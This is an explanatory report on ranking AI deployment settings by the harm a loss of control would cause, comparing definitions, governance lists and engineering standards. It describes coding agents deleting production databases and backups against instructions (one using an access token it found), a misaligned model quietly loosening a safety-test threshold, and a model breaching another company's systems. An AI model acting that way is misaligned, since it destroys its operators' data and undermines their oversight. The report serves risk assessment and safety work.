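# How to rank AI deployment settings by the stakes of losing control

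## Defining the settings and the failure to be compared

Loss of control over an AI system roughly means that people can no longer direct it, change it or switch it off when they need to. Lawmakers have taken up the idea quickly. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, note that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of advanced AI should identify and report. A federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy assess how likely loss of control is, and the European Union classes it as a systemic risk.

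Organisations give AI systems work that varies widely in its consequences. One system answers questions about parcels, another writes and runs code on a company's servers, and another helps officers choose targets. Close supervision takes skilled people and slows the work down, so no organisation supervises every system equally closely, and it helps to know where a loss of control would do the most harm. A ranking can compare settings on six criteria: how severe the harm is, whether anyone can undo it, how fast it comes, how widely it spreads, how hard opponents are trying to cause or exploit a failure, and how likely somebody is to notice and correct it in time. Scores on these criteria mean little unless all the scorers share the same definitions of a deployment setting and of the failure they are assessing.

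### Two definitions and a deleted database

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can use to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment of the evidence for which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers, has used a stricter definition, which also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Stix and colleagues singled out these two definitions because both came out of wide consultation. They point out that the European definition does not necessarily imply an irreversible loss, whereas the stricter one suggests that recovery may be impossible or extremely difficult.

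An ordinary event can show the difference. Suppose an online shop gives a coding agent (a language model that can run commands by itself) access to its servers and tells it to change nothing over a holiday weekend. At two in the morning, the agent deletes the production database, the live record of customers and orders. An engineer sees the alarms twenty minutes later, revokes the agent's credentials and restores the previous evening's backup, but the shop loses some hours of orders.

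There is a fair case that the event counts as loss of control under the European wording. The agent did not follow its instruction, so for twenty minutes nobody was reliably directing it, although the engineer could still shut it down and did. What "reliably" requires is open to argument. The event does not count under the stricter wording, because the way to regain control was short and obvious. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses loss of control and reliability under separate headings, and the shop's incident looks more like a reliability problem. The event would clearly count under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, whose definition covers any system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions. It would not count under a definition from the research organisation RAND, which requires potentially catastrophic consequences.

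Small changes to the story can affect which definitions it meets, in ways that are easy to get wrong. If the shop had no backup, the orders would be gone for good, but the loss of control would still be temporary because the engineer regained control in twenty minutes. If the agent had opened a second account for itself and started copies on rented machines before the engineer revoked the first account, the stricter definition would begin to apply, even though the agent may have broken nothing yet. If someone had told the agent to clear out a list of old tables and had included the live one by mistake, the agent would have done as it was told, and the deletion would be the shop's own expensive error.

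The wider definition is the better starting point for a ranking. If an event counted only when control was hard to regain, every case in the comparison would be hard to stop by definition. The ranking could then no longer separate settings by how soon people can step in, which is one of the most important things for it to measure. Stix and colleagues worry that a wide term invites false alarms, or "crying wolf", and that scepticism would follow. They propose sorting events by degree, from minor deviations up to human extinction. A ranking does something similar by including the deleted database and giving it a low score.

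The code refers to a model, and the European Commission states that the chapter applies to providers of models and doesn't cover AI systems. But a model can't delete anything without other software, and the code has providers consider the system architecture, the other software into which someone may integrate the model and the computing resources available when it runs, because these alter its effects. In this report, loss of control therefore means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI *system*, which is the model together with the software around it. Scoring how hard it is to regain control comes afterwards.

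### Stakes and likelihood

Stakes are the harm that follows if people lose control. How often they lose it is a separate matter, and ordinary talk of risk runs the two together. So does the law: the AI Act's definition of risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and the European Commission refers signatories to that definition when they are in doubt about the code's list of systemic risks. In symbols, the expected harm from a setting in a year is

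*p × H*,

where *p* is the number of times a year that people can expect to lose control and *H* is the average harm each time. A ranking by stakes is a ranking by *H*.

Two settings can have the same expected harm but very different stakes. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a shop's customer-service chatbot goes out of control 100 times a year, at a cost of $1,000 each time. An agent that switches circuits at an electricity substation does so once in a thousand years, at a cost of $100 million. The expected harm is $100,000 a year in both settings, but the stakes are 100,000 times higher at the substation. The substation is the high-stakes setting even though its agent is far more dependable.

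It is practical to leave *p* out at first because nobody could defend the figure of once in a thousand years. Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely any scenario is. They argue that researchers do not yet understand well enough which capabilities and tendencies of a model lead to loss of control, and they focus instead on the circumstances of its use, which people can inspect and change today. Most of *H* depends on those circumstances. An engineer can list the machines that a substation agent can switch, and the homes they supply, without any theory of how the model works.

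The separation between *p* and *H* is imperfect. An agent with more tools can do more damage and also has more ways to fail, and a system worth attacking will attract attackers, which raises *p*. *H* is also an average over failures that may be very different, so it can hide a rare one that is far worse than the rest. A ranking by stakes also doesn't settle what an engineer should work on next, since the chatbot that fails a hundred times a year may well deserve fixing first.

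### Why a sector is too coarse

Sectors are a reasonable first way to sort settings, but they are too broad to be the unit of comparison. Lists of high-stakes uses often go by sector, and Stix and colleagues give critical national infrastructure, the military and AI research as examples. They also contrast an AI that transcribes archives for a military with one that works in a targeting system. The customer is the same in both cases, and the underlying model might be too. But if the transcriber garbles a line in an old supply ledger, a historian gets a wrong figure and can go back to the scan, whereas a wrong entry in the targeting system can kill people who had nothing to do with the war.

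Many civilian uses rank above the transcriber. A system that adjusts doses on a hospital's infusion pumps does, but one that sends the hospital's appointment reminders probably does not. The ranking also depends on what a system can access, not only on what it is used for. If the archive holds classified papers and the transcriber has an internet connection, a loss of control could mean an irreversible leak, and the transcriber would rank much higher.

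The unit therefore has to be the use case together with the environment in which the system carries it out. Stix and colleagues call this pair the deployment context. "Deployment setting" means the same here, with the environment understood to include institutions (who is on duty, who acts on the output) as well as machines. Stix and colleagues also define *affordances* as the resources and opportunities in the environment through which a system can affect the world, such as a network connection, a payment account, or a person who will run a command if the system suggests it. *Permissions* are the authorisations people give the system to use those affordances.

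In the online shop case, the agent's affordance was a login that could write to the live database, but its permission over the holiday weekend was only to read. The distinction matters more for loss of control than for everyday operation, because a system that people no longer direct may not respect a permission that exists only as a sentence in its instructions. If the database server itself refuses the agent's write commands, the permission holds whatever the agent does. Affordances therefore set the outer limit of the harm to be scored, and permissions lower that limit only where something other than the system enforces them. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances and permissions, so an account of what a system can reach should include what users might be persuaded to grant it.

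### What to fix before scoring

Two people who score "a coding agent at an online shop" will disagree for bad reasons unless they first write down the same seven assumptions. The entries below give these assumptions for the invented shop.

| Assumption to fix | Entry for the shop's coding agent |
|---|---|
| Use case | Routine maintenance of the website's code |
| Environment | One company's servers; one engineer on call at night; an outside firm handles card payments |
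| What the system can reach | The live database, the nightly backups, the staff chat |
| Capability assumed | The current model, and any likely replacement within twelve months |
| Kind of failure | Malfunction, misalignment and hijacking, each with its own score |
| Threshold for serious harm | A death or serious injury, or losses above $10 million |
| Safeguards | One score without the backups and the read-only rule, one score with them |

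The kind of failure changes the scores a good deal, so a single score for "failure" would hide important differences. Stix and colleagues divide the possible triggers into misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what people intended, and pure malfunctions, which they think would still occur occasionally even if alignment were solved. Hijacking, in which an outsider takes over the system, also belongs on the list. They note that in defence, "loss of control" can already mean that an adversary has gained control of a weapon. At the shop, a malfunctioning agent breaks whatever is in its way and sets off the alarms. A misaligned agent might have reasons to keep the alarms from going off. A hijacker would probably leave the database running and copy the customer records.

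A capability score needs a date because a stronger model may find in seconds the backups that a weaker one, in the same role and with the same login, might never find. The European Commission asks developers to consider where research and adoption are heading as well as where they stand. It makes sense for a ranking to do the same, since a score based on last year's model can go out of date even if nothing else about the setting changes.

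Using the same threshold for every setting matters more than its exact level. Stix and colleagues take theirs from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, in which US agencies use a level of economic damage to identify events of national importance. Under the $10 million threshold in the table, the shop's lost orders almost certainly fall short of serious harm, even if the owner considers them serious. If the shop had set its own threshold at a day's takings and the substation's operator had set one at a regional blackout, their figures for the time to serious harm would not be comparable.

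Whether a score counts existing safeguards is the assumption that people most often leave unstated. A score that leaves them out measures the harm they are holding back, while a score that includes them measures the harm that remains if they work. Both are useful, and the European code takes developers through both by having them analyse a risk, judge whether it is acceptable, add mitigations if it is not, and then assess it again. But the two kinds of score can't be compared with each other. If safeguards are counted for one setting and not for another, a well-guarded power station can look less dangerous than an unguarded mailing list. Safeguards can also be counted when they shouldn't be. The table lists the shop's backups as a safeguard, but they are also among the things the agent can reach, and a backup that the agent can delete should not count until someone moves it out of the agent's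 reach.

### How a setting changes without anyone reclassifying it

All seven entries can be correct when somebody writes them and wrong a few weeks later. The clearest recent example comes from the war between the United States and Iran in spring 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false, and an AI chatbot had helped to produce it.

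The Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* retells CNN's account. Information about the ship's manifest came from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii. An analyst examined it with a chatbot, which combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Officers who received the report treated it as regular intelligence and began to prepare an interception. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the part AI had played in it, and stopped. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, they stopped before any action on the water.

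This account rests on four anonymous sources who spoke to one broadcaster. The many retellings add detail but no independent confirmation. CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and neither the command nor the Pentagon responded to its questions. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have since asked for inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish the failure either.

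Even taken at face value, the episode was not a loss of control under either definition, because nobody tried and failed to redirect the chatbot or switch it off. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while other outlets attribute it to the chatbot, and both accounts have some merit. The episode is useful here because the setting changed. If somebody had filled in the table when the analyst first opened the chatbot, the use case might have read "help an analyst to read documents", which is close to transcribing archives. By the end, the same tool was supplying the grounds for an armed boarding of a nuclear-armed state's ship.

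Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone altered the software or gave it new permissions in between. As far as they show, the chatbot could only ever produce text, but more people came to read that text and they were ready to do more in response. Justin Lynch, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, likewise says in an interview in The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* that this was a chatbot someone used for a job it was not meant for, not an autonomous weapon or specialised targeting tool. The second use of AI, for formatting, looks more harmless than the first but arguably changed the setting more, because it made a guess look like a finished intelligence product. A worse failure was possible by the same route, since an adversary who had planted a false document among the chatbot's open sources could have chosen which ship the Americans went after.

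The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* describes a January 2026 Pentagon strategy to give advanced AI tools directly to three million military and civilian personnel, "at all classification levels". Different parts of the government run different systems under different rules, with no common guidelines, and some intelligence officials told CNN that the pace of adoption was putting pressure on analysts to publish faster. One source said that similar false outputs had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. A general-purpose chatbot given to three million people has no single use case to enter in the table. Whoever ranks it must either split it into several settings, with barriers that keep the output of one from reaching another, or score the whole deployment by the most consequential decision its output can affect.

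It would also help to know when to score a setting again. The European code has developers choose trigger points for fresh evaluations of a model, such as elapsed time, training compute, user access and affordances in the narrow sense of new tools. The code does not bind the US military, but the analyst's second request would have met none of these example triggers, because it came from the same person and went to what may well have been the same tool. An organisation that deploys AI needs a trigger tied to the output, so that it scores the setting again whenever people with the power to act start to rely on that output. This works only if those people know that an AI system helped produce what they are reading, and in this case the officers preparing the boarding learned that only when someone took a second look.

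## Choosing the criteria

Lawmakers and AI developers have written lists of criteria for dangerous technology to decide which systems need extra rules, and engineers have written others to decide how carefully to build a brake controller or a missile launcher. None of these lists was written to rank AI deployment settings by the harm that follows a loss of control, so each covers only some of the six criteria.

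### Lists from AI governance

The European Commission's code of practice lists six "contributing characteristics" to help developers identify systemic risks. A risk may grow with a model's capabilities or with its reach. It may materialise faster than anyone can mitigate it, set off other risks in a chain reaction, or be difficult or impossible to reverse. It may also have an asymmetric impact, meaning that a few actors or events can cause disproportionate damage. Severity is not among the six because the Commission treats a significant impact on the EU market as essential to every systemic risk and lists it separately. Human oversight and the balance between attackers and defenders appear in a third list, of possible sources of risk. A ranking based on the six characteristics alone would therefore not score the severity of harm or the level of human oversight.

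Stix and colleagues offer a shorter test for what they call high-stakes deployment contexts. First, there must be reason to expect that a malfunction would have severe impacts. Second, the context must have features, such as high complexity and little time to respond, that make a malfunction more likely to grow into a rapid and unavoidable cascade. The second requirement draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that some accidents are nearly inevitable in systems with complex interactions between parts and no slack between steps. Stix and colleagues add that malfunctions in these contexts have worse consequences but are not necessarily more frequent, so the test is mainly about stakes.

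The test gives only a yes or a no, so it can't rank two settings that both pass. It also fits AI research badly. Stix and colleagues count AI research as high-stakes, but the harm there could be very slow. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a misaligned model that helps to write safety tests could quietly loosen a scoring threshold. The damage might come months or years later, when a more capable successor passes the weakened test. People would have plenty of time to respond, but they wouldn't know they needed to.

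Article 7(2) of the EU's AI Act has a longer list of criteria, which the Commission must consider before it adds a use to the Act's list of high-risk systems. They include how intense the harm could be and how many people it could affect, how autonomously the system acts, whether a human can override a decision that may lead to harm, and how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. The article also rules out treating any outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. This is a sensible guard against optimism, but it means the reversibility criterion doesn't separate minor injuries from deaths. The criteria omit speed and attackers. The Act excludes exclusively military uses, so the Commission could not use these criteria to classify a targeting system, but others could.

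OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company prepares for capabilities that create new risks of severe harm, and includes criteria for choosing which capabilities to track. As The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains, a capability qualifies only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. An immediate harm can therefore meet the last criterion even if people can repair it. Requiring the danger to be measurable is reasonable for a company that has to run tests, but it would be a poor rule for ranking deployment settings, because the failures that are hardest to measure may be the ones that nobody notices.

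These five conditions come from Version 2 of the framework, dated April 2025, and may change. OpenAI has said it is rewriting the document, much of which dates to 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026) also reported this on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Two weeks later, the company was still applying the framework to its new model, Astra, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* links to the announcement of Version 2.

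### Lists from safety engineering

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers who follow it imagine a malfunction in a particular driving situation, such as sudden braking on a motorway, and rate it in three ways:

- *Severity* runs from S0, for no injuries, to S3, for injuries that are fatal or that the victim may not survive.
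- *Exposure* runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the vehicle is in that driving situation.
- *Controllability* runs from C0 to C3 and describes how well the driver or other people on the road could avoid the harm. C3 is for malfunctions that fewer than nine in ten of them could handle.

The three ratings together give a level from A to D, with D the most demanding, or a finding that ordinary quality management is enough. Exposure measures how often the car would be in a situation where a brake controller failure is dangerous. How often the controller fails doesn't affect this rating, because the engineers assume the failure has happened.

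MIL-STD-882 is the US military's standard for system safety. Under revision E, issued in 2012 and amended in 2023, engineers assess most hazards by severity and probability. Past data rarely show how often a particular software function will fail, so engineers replace probability with the software's degree of control. The standard has five categories of control, which the table illustrates with the electricity substation.

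| Category | Role of the software | A substation agent in this category |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, and nobody can step in before an accident | Switches circuits with no independent protection |
| Semi-autonomous | Controls the equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act | Switches circuits, but a separate relay can cut the power first |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another device must complete, with independent backups | Proposes a switch, which an operator confirms and interlocks can block |
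| Influential | Supplies safety-related information for people's decisions | Forecasts demand for the control room |
| No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and supplies no safety-related information | Files the maintenance invoices |

The categories are useful because an engineer can place a system in one using a wiring diagram and a staff rota. They work less well for software that influences decisions it has no authority to make. The chatbot that helped produce the false report about a Chinese ship could only supply text, so it would probably have counted as influential, one step above the invoices, even though armed personnel prepared to board the ship.

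### What the lists cover

The next table compares the lists with the six criteria. "Partly" means that a list touches on the criterion or mixes it with another.

| List | Severity | Reversibility | Speed | Breadth and correlation | Adversarial pressure | Noticing and correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, contributing characteristics | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
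| Stix and colleagues, high-stakes test | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| AI Act, Article 7(2) | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| OpenAI, conditions for tracking | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| ISO 26262 | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| MIL-STD-882E, software | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |

Some entries are debatable. Both engineering standards get "partly" for speed because a driver or operator can step in only if there is time. MIL-STD-882E gets "partly" for reversibility because irreversible environmental damage can put a hazard in the standard's highest severity class.

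Two patterns are still fairly clear. The engineering standards cover whether someone can step in most thoroughly and barely cover many copies failing together, perhaps because their writers had one vehicle or one weapon in mind. The adversarial pressure column has the fewest entries. Engineers usually deal with attackers under separate security standards, and OpenAI deals with them when it models how people might misuse a capability, after it has decided to track that capability. This separation is hard to maintain for an AI agent that reads email from strangers, since the same message could confuse the agent by accident or hijack it by design.

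### The engineering criteria applied to an AI model

Barrett and colleagues applied the three car-safety criteria to a real AI deployment. Google DeepMind had published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend) because it lacked the necessary stealth or awareness of its own situation. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They found no assessment of how critical the deployment was, so they made one themselves.

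The reviewers gave severity the highest rating. DeepMind had not defined severe harm in the safety case, so they set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They thought the model could plausibly cause harm on that scale, for instance through an attack on critical infrastructure or a failure in Google's own services. Exposure depended on what DeepMind meant by "internal deployment". If the phrase covered all of Google, it took in about 185,000 employees and products with billions of users. The reviewers judged exposure substantial even if the phrase covered only DeepMind. They called controllability uncertain, because scheming is covert by definition and DeepMind had not specified its oversight in enough detail. They also pointed out that people who oversee AI tend to trust its output too much and to tire of alerts.

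Barrett and colleagues concluded that the deployment had high criticality. They wrote that a similar profile in a car or an aircraft would trigger the most stringent requirements, including quantitative risk targets and independent assessment, and that the safety case did not meet that standard. They attributed this to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular. Their rating is a best guess from public documents. They had little contact with the company and could not tell which teams used the model, or whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy.

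The review also shows that a criterion can change meaning when it moves to a new field. Car engineers use "exposure" to mean how often a car is in a dangerous situation, while the review uses it mostly to mean how many people and systems the model can reach, which is close to breadth. The review's meaning is probably more useful for AI, but anyone who uses the word should say which meaning they intend.

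### Why these six

A criterion is worth including if it can separate two settings that the other five would rank equally. Severity easily meets this test, and reversibility does too. For example, two AI agents at a clinic might each cause $5 million of damage, one by paying the wrong suppliers and the other by publishing patients' records. The bank can probably recall much of the money, but nobody can make the records private again.

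A criterion for speed distinguishes an agent that can black out a town in a second from one that lets a pipeline corrode for a year, even if the final damage is the same. A criterion for how well people can notice and correct problems would distinguish two waterworks with identical dosing agents if one has an independent sensor on the outlet and the other relies on the agent's own readings.

Breadth and correlation matter more for AI than for most machines. If a thousand pharmacies use a thousand different dosing programs, the programs fail at different times and neighbouring pharmacies can cover for each other. If all of them use the same model, one faulty update can stop them on the same morning. Barrett and colleagues note that AI systems can act at greater scale than human employees and are more likely to fail in the same way. They add that many copies of a model, each with modest access,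 might together have close to administrator access to a company's whole network, and could use it if they could communicate. Assessing any single copy would miss this.

Adversarial pressure is the hardest criterion to justify, because it seems to concern the likelihood of failure rather than its severity. Attackers do make failures more frequent, but they also make each one worse by choosing when and where it happens. A substation agent that malfunctions at random will usually do so on a mild day, whereas an attacker can wait for the coldest night of the year. The score should reflect only the added severity, although in practice scorers will find it hard to separate from the added frequency.

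### Why capability and likelihood stay fixed

Capability comes first among the European Commission's contributing characteristics, and OpenAI's framework is almost entirely about it. OpenAI placed Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity, which means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This rating is the same wherever Astra is installed, so it helps compare Astra with other models but can't show whether Astra would do more harm in a bank or in a hospital. That depends on the setting, including the tools and access Astra has there.

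There is also no agreed scale of capability. Stix and colleagues note that developers set their thresholds by different measures. In 2025, Anthropic's first threshold for automated AI research was the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, while Google DeepMind's was a substantial acceleration of AI progress.

An AI system may not need advanced capabilities to cause great harm. Barrett and colleagues cite two accidents that involved no advanced AI. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. They attribute both accidents to access to a privileged channel and the failure of ordinary checks.

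Holding capability fixed means assuming the same level of capability for every setting. The order of the settings can depend on which level is chosen. An isolated test environment would rank near the bottom with a weak model inside it, but much higher with a model that can break out, such as the unreleased OpenAI model that breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A careful scorer would therefore rank the settings twice, once for current models and once for the next generation, and check whether any change position.

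The ranking holds likelihood fixed because nobody could defend a figure for it. Bengio and colleagues observe that mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, and that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. MIL-STD-882E addresses the same difficulty for ordinary software in much the same way.

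### Where the criteria overlap

Severity and breadth both involve the number of people affected, so a scorer can easily count the same people twice. A workable rule is to score severity for one copy of the system at one site, and breadth by how far the failure can spread beyond that site. For a dosing agent, severity would then depend on the harm to patients at one hospital, and breadth on the number of hospitals that share the model.

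More severe harms also tend to be harder to reverse, since the worst are mostly deaths. Reversibility is therefore most useful for comparing harms in the middle of the range, such as losses of money, data and services. For example, the rule in Article 7(2) on health, safety and fundamental rights gives every harm it covers the same reversibility rating, so reversibility doesn't help compare them.

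Speed and correction are the most closely related criteria. If a failure takes an hour to do serious harm, a team that can stop it in five minutes can prevent that harm, but a team that needs a day can't. It is better to keep the two criteria separate than to merge them into a single margin of time, because their remedies differ. An engineer can slow the harm by limiting how many circuits an agent may switch in an hour, whereas correcting it sooner may require adding a night shift. An attacker who silences the alarms also makes correction slower without changing the speed of the harm. Because of these overlaps, simply adding up the six scores would give some harms extra weight.

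### A possible seventh criterion

The best candidate for a seventh criterion is dependence, or how much disruption switching the system off would cause. Stix and colleagues mention that stopping an AI system might require costly steps, such as shutting down or replacing critical servers. Suppose a hospital has let an AI system schedule its operating theatres for three years, and the people who used to do it by hand have left. Managers can still switch the system off, but they would have to cancel surgery. If it misbehaves, they may leave it running for another day while they look for an alternative.

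Dependence on AI tends to grow without anyone deciding that it should. Barrett and colleagues describe software teams that start by giving AI low-risk tasks such as documentation and unit tests. The model does well, so the teams give it more autonomy and check it less, until it writes most of the new software and people no longer understand the result. The reviewers call this a functional loss of control, which can happen even if the model is fully aligned, and they consider it highly plausible where oversight is weak. None of the six criteria would directly capture the early stages of this change, because the system's access and the possible damage may stay the same while people lose the ability to work without it.

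The case against a separate score for dependence is that it would count the same harm twice. Dependence already lengthens the correction time, because people hesitate to shut the system down, and adds to severity, because the shutdown itself hurts someone. For most settings it is enough to base the correction score on how soon managers would really switch the system off, and to include the harm from the shutdown under severity. A separate score makes more sense where a shutdown would do about as much damage as the failure, as it might at a hospital or in a payment network. Without one, a fast and reliable off switch could make such a setting look much safer than it is.

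## Scoring severity and reversibility

Severity covers how many people a failure harms and how badly it harms each one. Reversibility is how fully people can restore the earlier state, and how much money and effort that would take. Scorers need fixed reference points for both, since a loss that ruins a small company would be minor for a government.

### Putting a price on loss of control

Stix and colleagues looked for reference points in published accounts of AI disasters. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and extracted the scenarios, which were either detailed stories of how events led to an outcome or abstract arguments with as much causal detail. They then checked the scenarios against four definitions of loss of control, including the European Commission's and the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Forty scenarios met at least one definition,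 but only 12 of those were concrete enough for the researchers to estimate the economic damage.

Of the 12 scenarios, four end in human extinction, two involve engineered pandemics, and two involve disrupted infrastructure. The other four are a war, a theft by hacking, an economic collapse and a case of mass psychological manipulation. Stix and colleagues found an existing estimate for the same or a very similar event for half of the scenarios, and made a rough calculation for the rest. In one scenario, AI systems that run electricity grids impose blackouts to balance supply and demand. The researchers assume that 5 to 15% of demand in the European Union and the United States goes unmet for three months, or roughly 82 to 246 million megawatt-hours. They value each missing megawatt-hour at $10,000 to $15,000, so the damage comes to between about $0.8 trillion and $3.7 trillion. They use the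 average of those two figures, $2.26 trillion, as their point estimate.

The estimates run from $3 billion for the hacking scenario to $543.5 trillion for extinction. To fit them on one graph, Stix and colleagues convert dollars into a score from 0 to 100:

*score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)*

Damage of $1 scores 0 and damage of $550 trillion scores 100. The scale is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in damage adds about 6.8 points. The researchers also mark their threshold from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which in 2011 was $1 billion for a cyberattack on data, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. The base-10 logarithms of 1.4 billion and 550 trillion are 9.146 and 14.740, so the threshold scores 100 × 9.146 / 14.740, or about 62.

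The graph led Stix and colleagues to divide loss of control into three degrees:

- *Deviation* covers events below the national threshold, which cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* covers events that cause great damage and are difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- *Strict loss of control* covers events that are as severe as possible and permanent, notably human extinction.

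Eight of the 12 scenarios are Bounded and four are Strict. None is a Deviation, so the researchers infer that the term "loss of control" was not meant for small failures. The inference is weak because people who write about AI disasters have little reason to describe minor failures. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the study, calls the taxonomy approximate and recommends different legal obligations for each degree. These degrees may suit lawmakers, but they don't help much with a ranking, because every AI failure up to the time of the study fell below the threshold. A deleted database and an unwanted grocery order would get the same label.

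### Where the dollar figures mislead

The graph's two axes are severity and persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun. Scenarios in the literature rarely cover persistence, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both axes. All 12 points therefore lie on a diagonal line, and the persistence axis adds no information. The researchers argue that longer disasters usually cost more, as blackouts and recessions do, and that the two measures are roughly equivalent for these scenarios.

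A harm's severity and persistence can easily differ. An explosion that kills 200 people in a second is severe but not at all persistent. In the manipulation scenario, an AI email assistant slowly makes people more anxious about writing to each other, and years pass before everyone notices. This harm is mild for most people and very persistent, but it scores about 66 on both axes.

The email scenario also shows that a dollar figure can leave out much of the harm. Stix and colleagues assume that the assistant gives an anxiety disorder to 2.74 million more American adults, and multiply that number by $2,305, the average extra medical cost per person each year. The total of $6.3 billion includes medical costs but not the suffering caused by the anxiety itself.

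Deaths are even harder to price. The researchers estimate the cost of extinction by averaging $487 trillion, the total wealth of the world, and $600 trillion, which the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner estimated in 2004 by valuing a life at $50,000. US regulators tend to use $10 million or more. At $10 million each, eight billion deaths would cost $80,000 trillion, and extinction would score 115, above the scale's intended maximum of 100.

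Financial loss is also a poor measure of lost political control. A permanent dictatorship run with AI might have a growing economy and show no financial loss. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide their own future, because it is too uncertain. Two of their four extinction scenarios come from arguments about permanent disempowerment, but they price both as extinction.

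Stix and colleagues accept that better measures may exist. One suggestion is to score the damage to each affected person's health from 0 to 1 and add up the scores. But this can equate very different harms. If a ruined afternoon counts as one ten-thousandth of a death, an outage that ruins the afternoon for a million people counts as 100 deaths.

### Anchors for severity

It is simpler to keep deaths, money and other losses in separate columns. The failure then gets the highest level it reaches in any column.

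| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Other losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Below $100,000 | A few people lose some hours of work |
| 2 | Minor injuries | $100,000 to $10 million | A business or public office can't operate for days |
| 3 | One to nine deaths or serious injuries | $10 million to $100 million | A town loses an essential service for days |
| 4 | 10 to 99 deaths | $100 million to $1 billion | A region loses an essential service for weeks, or thousands of people wrongly lose their liberty |
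| 5 | 100 deaths or more | Above $1 billion | A country loses an essential service for weeks, or its people can no longer remove their government |

Most of the boundaries come from thresholds already in use. Level 3 starts at the threshold for serious harm in the online shop example. The Strategic National Risk Assessment uses a $100 million threshold for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure. The lower limits of level 5 come from the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case. From level 3 upwards, the table counts a death as roughly $10 million. Scorers can use a different rate if they apply it to every setting.

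A setting often needs two severity levels, one for a typical failure and one for the worst failure whose causes the scorer can describe. An agent that controls an electrical substation might get a 2 for a typical failure, which cuts power to a business park for a day, and a 4 for the worst, which leaves a region without power in winter.

### Stopping, restoring and compensating

When people say a harm has been "fixed", they may mean that it has stopped, that everything is back as it was, or that the victims have received money. Stix and colleagues use a row of falling dominoes to distinguish the first two. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the row midway, which is separate from standing the fallen dominoes up again. Compensation differs from both because it gives the victims something else in place of what they lost.

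The deletion of PocketOS's database shows why the distinction matters. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and customer records. On 24 April 2026, the company's AI coding agent deleted the live database and the backups with a single command to Railway, which hosted them, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Rental companies lost reservations, and some couldn't find the records of people who had arrived to collect their cars.

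The loss looked permanent at first. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, explains that customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, whereas a deletion through its programming interface took effect at once and could not be undone. The agent had used the programming interface, with an access token it found on the user's machine. Earlier that month, in a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee had told another customer that this kind of deletion was immediate and permanent. But Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway restored PocketOS's data, apparently in full. The founder announced the recovery on 27 April, three days after the deletion.

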